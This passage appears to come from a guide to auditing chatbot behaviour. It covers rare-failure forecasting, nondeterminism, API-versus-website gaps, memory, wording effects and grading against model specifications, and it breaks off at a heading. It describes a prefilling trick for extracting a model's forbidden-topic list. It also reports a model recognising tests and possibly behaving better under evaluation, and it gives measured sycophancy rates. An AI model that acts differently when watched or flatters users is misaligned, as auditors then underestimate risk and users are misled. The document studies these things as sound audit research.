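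A failure can easily stay out of the test and turn up in use. If it occurs with probability ε, the chance that m test answers miss it and at least one of N later answers shows it is, as *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) sets out,

(1 − ε)ᵐ · [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]

If each answer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a particular failure, there is about a 99% chance that a test of 1,000 answers will miss the failure and that it will then occur at least once in a million answers in use.

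### Searching for rare failures

Auditors can reduce the amount of testing needed by using information that a simple count of violations discards. Each prompt x has its own probability r(x) of producing an answer that violates the rule. A prompt with an r(x) of 1% is more worrying than one with an r(x) of one in a billion, even if both have so far produced only refusals. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call r(x) the "elicitation probability". They used the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be in a much larger deployment.

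The forecast assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the negative natural logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose that the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 0.1%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1%. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 6.9 and 4.6, so the factor is two-thirds. Applying it again gives 3.1 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, a probability of about 5%, and 2.0 for the riskiest in 100,000, a probability of about 13%. This example uses only two values, but in the actual method the researchers fit a line to the ten highest values in the test.

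To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 requests for help with each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They calculated how likely the models under test were to give a particular harmful answer to each request, then split the requests into small test sets and large simulated deployments. When they used 900 requests to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of sizes they tried, the forecast for the single riskiest request was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

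A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it still helps a developer to learn that the worst request will probably succeed 5% of the time rather than one time in a million. An outside auditor faces two larger problems. First, most of the experiments read the probability of a fixed sentence directly from the model, which many commercial services do not allow. Estimating the probabilities from repeated answers also gave accurate forecasts, but it took at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests. Second, the method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same source. If a failure has an unusual trigger that is absent from the test, it does not affect the ten highest values, so a line through them cannot predict it.

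*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model produces rare outputs, using only queries. The method breaks a rare event into stages. If 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those an extremely long one, then the probability of an extremely long answer is 0.1%, though no stage required finding anything rarer than one in ten. At each stage, the software makes small changes to the prompts that produced the longest answers and keeps the changed versions whose answers are still long enough. With as few as 200 queries, this gave estimates of how often models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write excessively long answers. However, the prompts come from a mathematical procedure that strings tokens together, and Eshra and colleagues warn against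 reading the estimates as rates in real use. The estimates are useful for comparing models on the same artificial prompts.

Sometimes the auditor does not know what to look for. A specification may list the subjects that a model should decline to discuss, but the model may refuse others as well. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a program that searches for such refusals. It relies on prefilling, a feature of some APIs that lets the caller write the first words of the model's answer. The search runs in a loop:

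1. The program asks about "a sensitive topic" and starts the answer with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes (1)". The model continues the list.
2. The program keeps the first ten items and drops any that duplicate earlier ones.
3. For each new item, the model writes six requests about it, and the program sends them without the prefilled opening. If the model fails to cooperate at least half the time, the item counts as refused.
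4. Each refused item becomes a starting point for another round.

The researchers first tried this on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose published training data covers 36 kinds of request that it should refuse. Within 1,000 prompts, the search found 30 of them according to the paper's results table, or 31 according to its abstract. Asking the model directly what it refuses found 28, only two or three fewer. The search helped much more on DeepSeek-R1-70B, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, where it found refusals that direct questions had missed on Taiwan, human rights, protests and other subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party.

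The most useful finding concerned R1-1776, a version of the DeepSeek model that Perplexity had retrained to remove this censorship. Perplexity had tested it with a fixed set of questions and found no censorship. The search found ten groups of political topics that the full version answered but a compressed version still refused. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service had been running the compressed version, and Perplexity fixed the problem by April 2025.

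A search like this can prove that a refusal exists, but it can't show how many users encounter it, whether the developer intended it, or whether the list is complete. The researchers knew what they had missed on Tulu-3 only because its training data is public. When they wrote, OpenAI, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok did not offer prefilling.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Most of the variation is deliberate. The software picks tokens at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, it uses the model's probabilities as they are. Lower settings favor the more likely tokens. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so in principle the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

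Setting a model to always pick the most likely token usually doesn't make its outputs identical, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server saves time by processing many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer may differ too.

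Many engineers had blamed varying outputs on the chips, whose thousands of processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, showed that the same calculation on the same batch gives identical results every time. But the batch changes with the number of other people using the service.

To measure this effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. The replacement routines are slower.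 In a trial with a smaller model, they took 42 seconds to process a set of requests, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software.

Other developers have adopted this, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding it to SGLang, a widely used program for running models. But an outsider who queries a commercial service can't switch it on, because the company that runs the service has to do that. The outsider can't control the hardware either, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of processors can change a model's answers, especially in models that reason at length before they answer, where a small early difference has more time to grow.

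An auditor also should not set the temperature to zero just to make the results tidier, because that tests a different behavior from the one users get. In the earlier example, where the model names the wrong capital of Australia one time in twenty, a test at temperature zero would find no errors. Setting the temperature to zero can also increase the variance between prompts, as Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. A prompt the model got right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a prompt it got right 40% of the time becomes one it never gets right. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the variance.

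### More repeats or more prompts

With a budget of 10,000 queries, an auditor could send 100 prompts 100 times each or 10,000 prompts once. The choice matters because the estimate has two sources of error. One is luck in which prompts ended up in the test, and the other is luck in which answers the model gave. For m prompts sent k times each, Miller's analysis gives

variance of the estimated rate = B/m + W/(mk)

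Here B is the variance of r(x) across prompts, and W is the average variance across answers to the same prompt. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

Suppose B is 0.0225 and W is 0.025. These values fit a model that violates the rule 5% of the time on average, but much more often on some prompts than on others.

| Prompts (m) | Answers to each (k) | Total queries | Standard error |
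|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1.5 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.2 points |

From the first row to the second, the number of queries rises a hundredfold, but the error falls by less than a third. Even unlimited repeats would leave it at 1.5 points, because they do not change B/m. An auditor who treated the 10,000 answers in the second row as independent would report an error of 0.2 points, about a seventh of the true error.

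Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both sources of error on 16 models. Each model attempted 99 programming problems five times under each of two sets of instructions. On about 80% of the problems, on average, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. Unlimited repetition would therefore have narrowed the margin of error by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% at most. Treating all the runs as independent made the margin for new problems about half as wide as it should have been. With the correct margins, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate.

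That study used a low temperature and tasks with a definite right answer, so W was small. It can be larger when the model writes freely. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) asked models for new uses for plastic bottles and found that differences between answers to the same prompt accounted for 11–34% of the total variance. An auditor can find the right balance between prompts and repeats by sending a few dozen prompts two or three times each and estimating B and W from the answers. Further repeats are not worth their cost once W/k is well below B.

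Additional prompts help only if they test something new. An auditor who uses ten thousand rewordings of the same 20 questions learns about only those 20 questions. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, accounting for this overlap tripled the standard error.

Repetition is the right choice when the question is about particular prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent the same 313 harmful requests to five open models without trying to get around their safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, at temperature zero, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each one 10,000 times at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. The figure for Olmo-3-7B rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B started at 1.6%, like Llama, but rose to 63.9%.

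These numbers matter most for a determined user, who can keep asking. They also depend heavily on the accuracy of the software that graded the answers. If it wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of the requests would have at least one such error.

### What a screenshot proves

Much public evidence about chatbots consists of screenshots. Somebody posts an alarming answer, and a journalist or the company types in the same prompt and gets a harmless one. On a social media platform, a missing post would be a reason to doubt the screenshot, or at least to ask whether someone deleted the post, but failing to reproduce a chatbot's answer is only weak evidence that the chatbot never gave it. If an answer has a 2% chance of appearing each time, there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that it won't appear in 50 tries. It takes 149 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it again.

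How much failed retries count against a screenshot depends on how often the model would give that answer if the screenshot were real. Suppose an editor thinks the screenshot is equally likely to be authentic or fake, and that the answer, if authentic, would appear in 2% of tries. After 50 tries without seeing it, the editor should still give the screenshot a 27% chance of being authentic. If the answer would appear half the time, 50 failed tries would practically rule out authenticity. The retries also have to match the original conditions, which is difficult because a screenshot rarely shows the whole prompt, which may include earlier messages and saved notes about the user, and the company may have changed the model since.

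An authentic screenshot proves only that the model can give that answer to that prompt, so r(x) is above zero. People choose which screenshots to post, and some regenerate the answer until they get one worth posting. If a million people ask a similar question, somebody will probably get an answer that has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing. A company's screenshot of a good answer has the same weakness. To estimate how often an answer appears, an auditor can send the full prompt a few hundred times and report the count. If none of 300 answers is harmful, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful answers is about 1%.

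### Controlled experiments

Auditors also benefit from being able to get outputs on demand. Hannák and colleagues needed matching accounts and carefully timed searches to isolate the effect of one trait on Google's results. An auditor using a model's API can start every conversation from the same blank state and change a single word in the prompt. They do not have to wait for anyone to post about a subject, and they can test how a model responds to a suicidal user without putting a real person at risk.

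An auditor might send the same request for legal advice 1,000 times with one name in it and 1,000 times with another. If 4% of the answers in the first group break a rule and 7% in the second do, the difference of three percentage points has a standard error of about one point and is unlikely to be due to chance. Because only the name differed, the auditor can attribute the difference to it for that request. To make a general claim, they would have to repeat the comparison with many different requests.

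Auditors gain even more when they compare two models, because they can give both the same prompts and compare the results prompt by prompt. Both models then face the same hard prompts. Miller calculates that when the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this can cut the variance of the difference by a third without extra queries. Platform auditors can rarely make such comparisons, because they can't run last year's recommendation algorithm on today's users.

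Williams and colleagues used experiments of this kind to find out why their forecasts had failed. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that users had begun with GPT-5.2, and then conversations begun with GPT-5.4 itself. The results were similar, so the change in conversations was not the main problem. The largest errors came from differences between the test software and the live service. Without those differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

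A model may, however, recognize that it is being tested. When the same researchers showed GPT-5.2 records of its own behavior and asked which came from tests, it identified at least 98.9% of the runs in every group of conventional tests and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Most of the tests were recognizable from exam-style questions and similar formatting. In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, auditors will underestimate r. They can reduce this risk by building their prompts from real conversations, since GPT-5.2 showed suspicion in the simulated deployments at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

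## Answers that depend on wording, conversation history and interface

An auditor who types a question into a chatbot supplies only part of the prompt. If m is the user's message and c is everything else that affects the answer, the violation rate depends on both, and the rate among all users who send m is

r(m) = Σ P(c | m) · r(m, c)

where P(c | m) is the share of those users whose message reaches the model in context c. A test from a fresh account measures one term of this sum. "The model says X" is therefore incomplete until the auditor also reports c.

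### The layers around the model

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, divide the path from message to answer into nine layers. For an auditor, the most important parts of that path are:

- Routing. The company's software decides which model handles the message. The choice may depend on the user's subscription or on a trial of a new version.
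- The system prompt.
- Memory, meaning notes that the service has saved about the user, along with any standing instructions from the user.
- Earlier turns of the conversation.
- Search results and the output of other tools.
- The message itself, including its wording and language.
- Settings such as temperature and how long the model reasons before answering.
- Filters, which are separate programs that can block a message or replace an answer.

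Auditors can easily mistake the effect of another software layer for the model's own behavior. In 2024 Microsoft's chatbot Copilot responded to many election questions with "Looks like I can't respond to this topic". Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, examined the web page's code and concluded that a separate layer, which Microsoft had added that May, was probably blocking the answers. Without that layer, the same model might have answered every question.

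Using an API avoids many of these layers, because the model receives little beyond what the caller sends. This makes experiments cleaner but less representative of the product most people use.

### The same question through the API and the website

Between March and May 2026, Wang, Baumann and colleagues compared the API and chat website versions of seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by sending both the same questions. The questions came from nine standard tests, six on general knowledge and reasoning and the other three on social bias, factual reliability and sycophancy (a model's tendency to side with whoever is asking). The researchers asked each question five times, always in a new chat, with memory off and web search off where possible. They sent each question to the API and the website within seconds, so an update was unlikely to come between the two.

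All seven systems scored lower on the website than through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). The gap was negligible for school science questions (99.0% against 98.6%) and largest for sycophancy. The sycophancy test pairs posts by people asking whether they behaved badly with versions that reverse the moral situation. A model that sides with the writer in both versions is being sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this for 27% of the pairs through the API and 56% on the website, so an auditor who used only the API would have measured about half the rate found on the website.

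Which model scored higher on the social bias test depended on the interface. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% versus 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% versus 93.9%).

The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the website. Adding publicly circulated system prompts reduced the average absolute gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing how long the models reasoned had little effect. The researchers could not confirm that each website ran the same weights as the API model of the same name, so different models may account for some of the gap. Whatever the cause, an auditor who wants to know what users receive has to test the website.

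*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) reports larger differences on a single question. Models had to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of a claim that used evolutionary biology to support ethnic nationalism. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast gave it an average of 75 through the API. On the website, 13 of 15 answers were 0, and the other two were 40 and 42. Three months earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 had answered 25 every time through the API but refused to give a rating in all 15 attempts on the website.

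The researchers set the API's temperature to zero but could not control the website's. Temperature is unlikely to explain the Claude result, though, because a model that refuses 15 times out of 15 when it samples tokens at random should also refuse when it always picks the most likely token.

Websites do not always give more cautious answers than APIs. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compares seven models' answers to psychological questionnaires, and the models scored lower on hostility through the API.

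### Long conversations

Many people talk to chatbots for much longer than one question. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested whether ChatGPT encourages delusional or conspiratorial thinking over 20 turns. They started with 14 opening messages, about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur, and had another model, Kimi K2, write the user's replies as each conversation went on. They ran each opening on both GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the API and the website, for a total of 56 conversations. On the website, research assistants pasted in every message by hand. Two research assistants graded each answer for four helpful behaviors, such as pushing back, and four harmful ones, such as reinforcing a delusion.

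GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for harmful behavior through the API as on the website, and it referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website. With GPT-5, the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction, so auditors can't use a fixed correction to estimate website results from API results.

On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help about equally often overall, but at different points in the conversation. GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and less often after that, whereas GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern is better for a user whose delusion is deepening, but neither a single-question test nor an average over 20 turns would reveal it.

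The size of these gaps is uncertain. Each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations, and the two graders' scores for individual behaviors correlated at just 0.41. Because the simulated user reacted to each answer, the conversations also diverged after the first turn. The API requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Scarso and colleagues had stopped using OpenRouter after its results differed from those of the companies' own APIs by up to 10 points.

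Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 through the API with an August test that used the same 14 openings. In August, harmful behavior outweighed helpful behavior about ten to one. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name had not changed.

### Memory and real users' accounts

The ChatGPT conversations in that study were temporary chats, so they did not test the effect of memory. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users with established accounts to paste 13 prompts into their own chats and return the answers. They also sent the same prompts to the matching models through the API. Tesla appeared in 93% of the API's answers to a prompt for company recommendations, but in only 35% of the answers that users received.

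Personalization may not explain the whole difference, since Wang, Baumann and colleagues found that websites and APIs give different answers even with memory off. Hannák and colleagues had separated the two effects in their study of Google by running every search from fresh accounts as well. The equivalent for a chatbot would be

D(user's account, fresh account) − D(fresh account, fresh account)

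with every account on the same website. Wang, Ho and Koyejo had no fresh accounts on the website, so they measured the combined effect of interface and personalization.

Memory can also make a model less truthful. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which users express misconceptions about science, medicine or morals, and tested three memory systems with five families of models. Memory increased sycophancy in every condition, with rates up to 40% higher than when the model had the full conversation in its prompt. This seemed to happen mainly because memory systems save short extracts of what users say, which can keep a misconception but omit the correction that followed.

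In contrast, *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalization made no significant difference to how often eight of nine models agreed with a user's wrong answer to a philosophy question. Both results could be right if the effect depends on whether the saved notes contain the mistake. Auditors should therefore report whether memory was on and what it contained.

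### Why a conversation is harder to imitate than a feed

A personalized feed also depends on history, and a test account can build a viewing history by watching chosen videos. The number of possible histories is vast, but each step is a choice from a catalog, and an auditor can copy a real person's history video by video. In a chat, the user writes each message in response to the last answer, which varies from run to run. Even if only ten messages made sense at each point, a 20-turn conversation could take 10²⁰ paths. A fixed script soon stops making sense, because its fifth message may reply to something the model did not say this time.

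Auditors can partly control for history through a model's API, which feeds don't allow. They can send a complete conversation, including the model's replies, and request only the next answer, as Williams and colleagues did with real ChatGPT conversations. Every run then starts from the same history, though without the website's other layers.

Memory is harder to imitate. Wang, Ho and Koyejo tried to do so by placing other people's past chats, or a short description of an invented user, before each question. The descriptions tended to produce more varied recommendations than real accounts did. Auditors can therefore use invented users to show that a model's answers depend on who is asking, but not to measure how much the answers vary among real users.

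### Wording and the apparent identity of the user

Research on political bias provides the longest record of how wording affects results. From 2023, researchers gave chatbots the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and often reported that ChatGPT was left-wing and libertarian. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 such studies and found that 10 had pressed the model to choose one of the four answers. Without that pressure, three of the four GPT models they tested never chose one.

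Even when a model did choose, small changes in wording affected the result. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement, its economic and social scores both moved more than twice as far from the center. When they asked it to write freely, it disagreed with 19 statements it had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice format. Röttger and colleagues recommended using tests that resemble real use and making "local" claims that apply only to the setting tested.

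Those models are out of date, but newer ones are also sensitive to wording. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models in 14 languages while varying the instructions, the answer format and the order of the options. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, though changing the language often moved the result by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10. The order of the options can matter much more. A program that always picked the first option, regardless of the statement, would score 4.36 points toward the authoritarian end. Auditors can cancel this error by also running the test with the options reversed.

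The answers also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 questions, drawn from American opinion surveys, on which Democrats and Republicans disagree most. By default, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to 14–43%. An introduction from a progressive Democrat raised it to 85–93%, and one from a university researcher changed the default share by no more than five percentage points.

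Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the default lean partly reflects the models' prediction about who is asking. On the 30 most partisan questions, the models predicted 75% of the time that the person asking wanted the Democratic answer. The models may instead have treated the opening phrase as an instruction to answer as a conservative Republican. Either way, an auditor who used only the default prompt would have missed the change.

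The kind of question also affects the political lean an audit measures. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found the usual left-wing lean when 66 models completed a Swiss political questionnaire. But when nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referenda, their questionnaire answers did not predict their votes. Two voted no on 83–94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative.

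### Language

Stanusch and colleagues tested how language affected Copilot's election filter before the European and American elections of 2024. They wrote 100 questions that voters might ask, half about each election, translated them into nine other languages and sent every version twice, making 2,000 queries in all. Copilot blocked 93% of the English questions about the European election, but only 28% of the Dutch ones and 23% of the Greek ones. The number of speakers does not explain the pattern, since the lowest rate for the American election was in German, at 20%.

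Three months later, the researchers repeated the test by hand with 50 questions about the European election in four languages. The share of questions Copilot blocked had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish, and was about 30% in all four languages. An auditor who checked only whether Copilot treated languages equally would have recorded an improvement. Stanusch and colleagues considered the lower rate a failure because they wanted Copilot to block election questions consistently. Someone who thinks voters should get answers might disagree, but both would need the rate for each language to support their view.

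### A crossed test design

Suppose a specification says that the model should correct a user's false belief about a medicine. An auditor writes 20 questions that contain such beliefs and varies four factors:

| Factor | Versions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | From neutral to insistent | 10 |
| Language | English, German, Polish, Dutch, Romanian, Greek | 6 |
| Memory | Empty; unrelated notes; notes containing the false belief | 3 |
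| Interface | API; website | 2 |

On the API, the auditor has to paste the notes into the prompt. A crossed design tests every combination, which gives 10 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 360 cells. Asking each question once in every cell produces 7,200 answers, 3,600 of them on the website. Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited themselves to 150 website queries every three hours, and at that pace the website queries would take three days.

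Changing one factor at a time from a standard cell takes only 18 cells, but it can miss failures that depend on a combination of factors. Suppose the model fails 30% of the time on the website, in Greek, with the false belief in memory, and 2% of the time everywhere else. The smaller design never tests that combination, so it would show a failure rate of about 2% in every cell. In the crossed design, ten cells would stand out, though the average over all 360 would still be only 2.8%.

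Each new factor multiplies the work. If the auditor also asks every question at the 1st, 5th and 20th turns of a conversation, the audit has 1,080 cells. The website half then needs 3,600 × (1 + 5 + 20) = 93,600 messages, which would take 78 days, and the company could change the model several times in that period.

Auditors can test a sample of the cells instead. Debevc and colleagues tested 300 of up to 134,400 possible combinations for each model. They chose the 300 by Latin hypercube sampling, which makes each version of each factor appear about equally often. Such a sample gives good estimates of each factor's average effect but can miss an unusual combination. If the auditor in the example tested 60 of the 360 cells, the chance of missing all ten bad ones would be about 16%. A full crossing is more practical through an API. *IssueBench* (2025) combines 212 political issues, 3 ways of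 framing each and 3,916 templates for writing requests into 2,490,576 prompts.

### What stays the same, and what to publish

Chatbots still have some very stable behavior to audit. Scarso and colleagues also asked about two uncontroversial claims, and every model, on both interfaces and in all four rounds of testing, gave average scores of 95–100 to a basic principle of evolution and 0–5 to a discredited theory of inheritance. The two models that Röttger and colleagues tested with ten wordings stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart every time. *MillStone* (2025) cites earlier research in which large models' value judgments were consistent across languages, paraphrases and types of question, at times more so than people's. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such consistency may indicate a genuine leaning.

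An auditor can therefore establish that a behavior is stable only across the factors that the test varied. The left-wing lean that Törnberg and Schimmel measured appeared in six models on three political tests, but a single phrase about the user reversed it in most cases. What an auditor can establish also depends on the number of answers. If the medicine test found no failures in 7,200 answers, the average failure rate for those 20 questions across the 360 cells would probably be below 0.04%. But each cell has only 20 answers, so the rate in any one cell could still be as high as 14%.

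For others to judge such a claim, the auditor should publish:

- the exact text of every prompt, including translations, earlier turns and any notes placed in memory;
- the interface, subscription, country, dates and model name;
- the settings for memory, search, reasoning and temperature, as far as the auditor could see or control them;
- the combinations tested and those left out;
- the answers themselves, with the number of answers and violations in each cell.

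Researchers often omit even basic details. Eight of the 12 studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed did not report settings such as temperature. Other details, such as the current system prompt, may be available only from the company.

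## Judging free text against a written specification

Once an auditor has collected a chatbot's answers, someone has to decide which of them break the specification. Platform auditors often have an easier task at this stage because they study discrete decisions, such as whether a platform removed or labeled a post, or where it ranked the post. Researchers don't dispute what the platform did, though they may disagree about whether a removal was justified.

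In the EU, platforms must also record their reasons for restricting content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that under Article 17 of the DSA, a hosting service that removes or restricts a user's content must give that user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons. Article 24(5) requires online platforms to send these statements to the public DSA Transparency Database. In late July 2026, the database's search page listed about 3.2 billion statements from the previous six months. Some statements give little detail; two entries from 25 July, for items that Google Shopping and TikTok had made less visible, gave the ground only as "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". But a researcher can still learn from these entries which platform acted, when, and what kind of restriction it imposed.

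A chatbot's refusal is text in a private conversation. It creates no such public entry and may not mention a rule. Some refusals reject the whole request, while others decline part of it and help with the rest, so graders first have to agree on what counts as a refusal. Slanted answers are harder to spot because nothing in the text marks where the model left out an argument.

### Why the rules are hard to apply

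Some rules in a specification are easy to grade. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes one of OpenAI's test conversations, in which a developer has instructed a bot to reply only with a single haiku and a user asks for three. The reply complies only if it is a single haiku.

Many rules require more judgment. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) counts 405 separate rules in OpenAI's Model Spec. The Spec assigns its sections to five levels of authority. A higher-level rule overrides a lower-level one, but this does not settle conflicts between rules at the same level. Some rules are absolute limits, and others are defaults or considerations to weigh. Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, an essay for the research organization GovAI, that a ban on certain content is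 easier to assess than a balance between two principles. The model should also address a user's "implied intent", which graders have to infer from a few lines of conversation.

Take the Model Spec's clause on transforming text. The model should not alter "any aspects of the text" that the user or developer did not ask it to change. Xie and colleagues found that this can collide with a clause at the same level, under which code for practical use "should typically be executable with no syntax errors". Suppose a user pastes in this Python function, which lacks a colon at the end of its first line, and asks the model to add explanatory comments and return only the code:

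```
def area(width, height)
    return width * height
```

Two plausible answers add the same comment but treat the error differently.

| Clause | Answer A leaves the colon out | Answer B inserts the colon |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing the user didn't ask to change | Complies | Violates |
| Code should run | Violates | Complies |

Three graders could all read the clauses correctly and still reach different verdicts. One might pass A because the user asked only for comments and the word "typically" allows exceptions. The user could be a teacher preparing an exercise on syntax errors. Another might pass B because hardly anyone wants broken code, so adding the colon serves the implied intent. A third might fail both for not mentioning the problem, and prefer an answer that leaves the line alone but points out the missing colon in a comment. That would warn the user, though the code still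 wouldn't run.

Xie and colleagues call this an inconsistency because no answer can satisfy both rules. One could also call it an ambiguity, since "typically" allows exceptions and it is unclear from the text whether this case is one. They found it by having a language model search groups of related rules for situations in which two rules at the same level conflict. The search produced 13 candidates, of which the researchers confirmed five. Others concerned fictional portrayals and sycophantic reassurance. OpenAI responded positively to the report and began internal discussions. Five conflicts among 405 rules is few, but the search covered only contradictions, not vague wording.

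### Testing models against their developers' rules

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed as a minimum standard that a company's model should follow the company's specification, as judged by the company's own model. The researchers took 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and 23 from Google DeepMind's rules for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot. For each statement, GPT-4.1 invented situations and wrote prompts to test it. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in total, chosen to produce a range of good and bad answers. Sixteen models answered them, and model graders marked each answer as compliant or not.

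By this standard Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. These scores are a poor basis for ranking the companies, because each faced different rules and a vaguer document is easier to satisfy. Chan also notes that it is unclear whether Sparrow's rules still apply to Google's models. The scores do not measure how often the models comply in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose prompts that would produce some failures.

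The results for individual rules are more informative. OpenAI's specification called for refusals of about one sentence, without preaching. Graders could apply that rule easily, and Anthropic's models often broke it with long explanations. Another rule required models to prevent imminent harm, but also to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. Graders failed models for explaining how to perform CPR, even though it can prevent imminent harm. Ahmed and colleagues blamed both the rule's wording and the graders' literal reading of it, so the low scores on that rule are not evidence that models neglect people in emergencies.

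*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looks for requests that set principles against each other, whereas Ahmed and colleagues tested one statement at a time. The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew random pairs, and had models write requests that forced a choice between the two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered more than 300,000 such requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favored each value, and the researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

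Three model graders then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the full Model Spec. They could label an answer "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous", and the researchers counted the last two as failures. In a random sample of 1,000 requests, at least one of the five models failed on 23.9% and all five failed on 1.1%. Among 1,000 requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly, the figures were 82.1% and 5.1%.

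Zhang and colleagues treat a failure by all five models as a likely sign of a fault in the specification. That inference is persuasive when the models tried very different answers and none passed, but less so when they all did the same thing. For example, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec allows the model to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. The researchers see a conflict between that permission and the principle of factual accuracy, but the models may have just broken a rule.

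### How often graders agree

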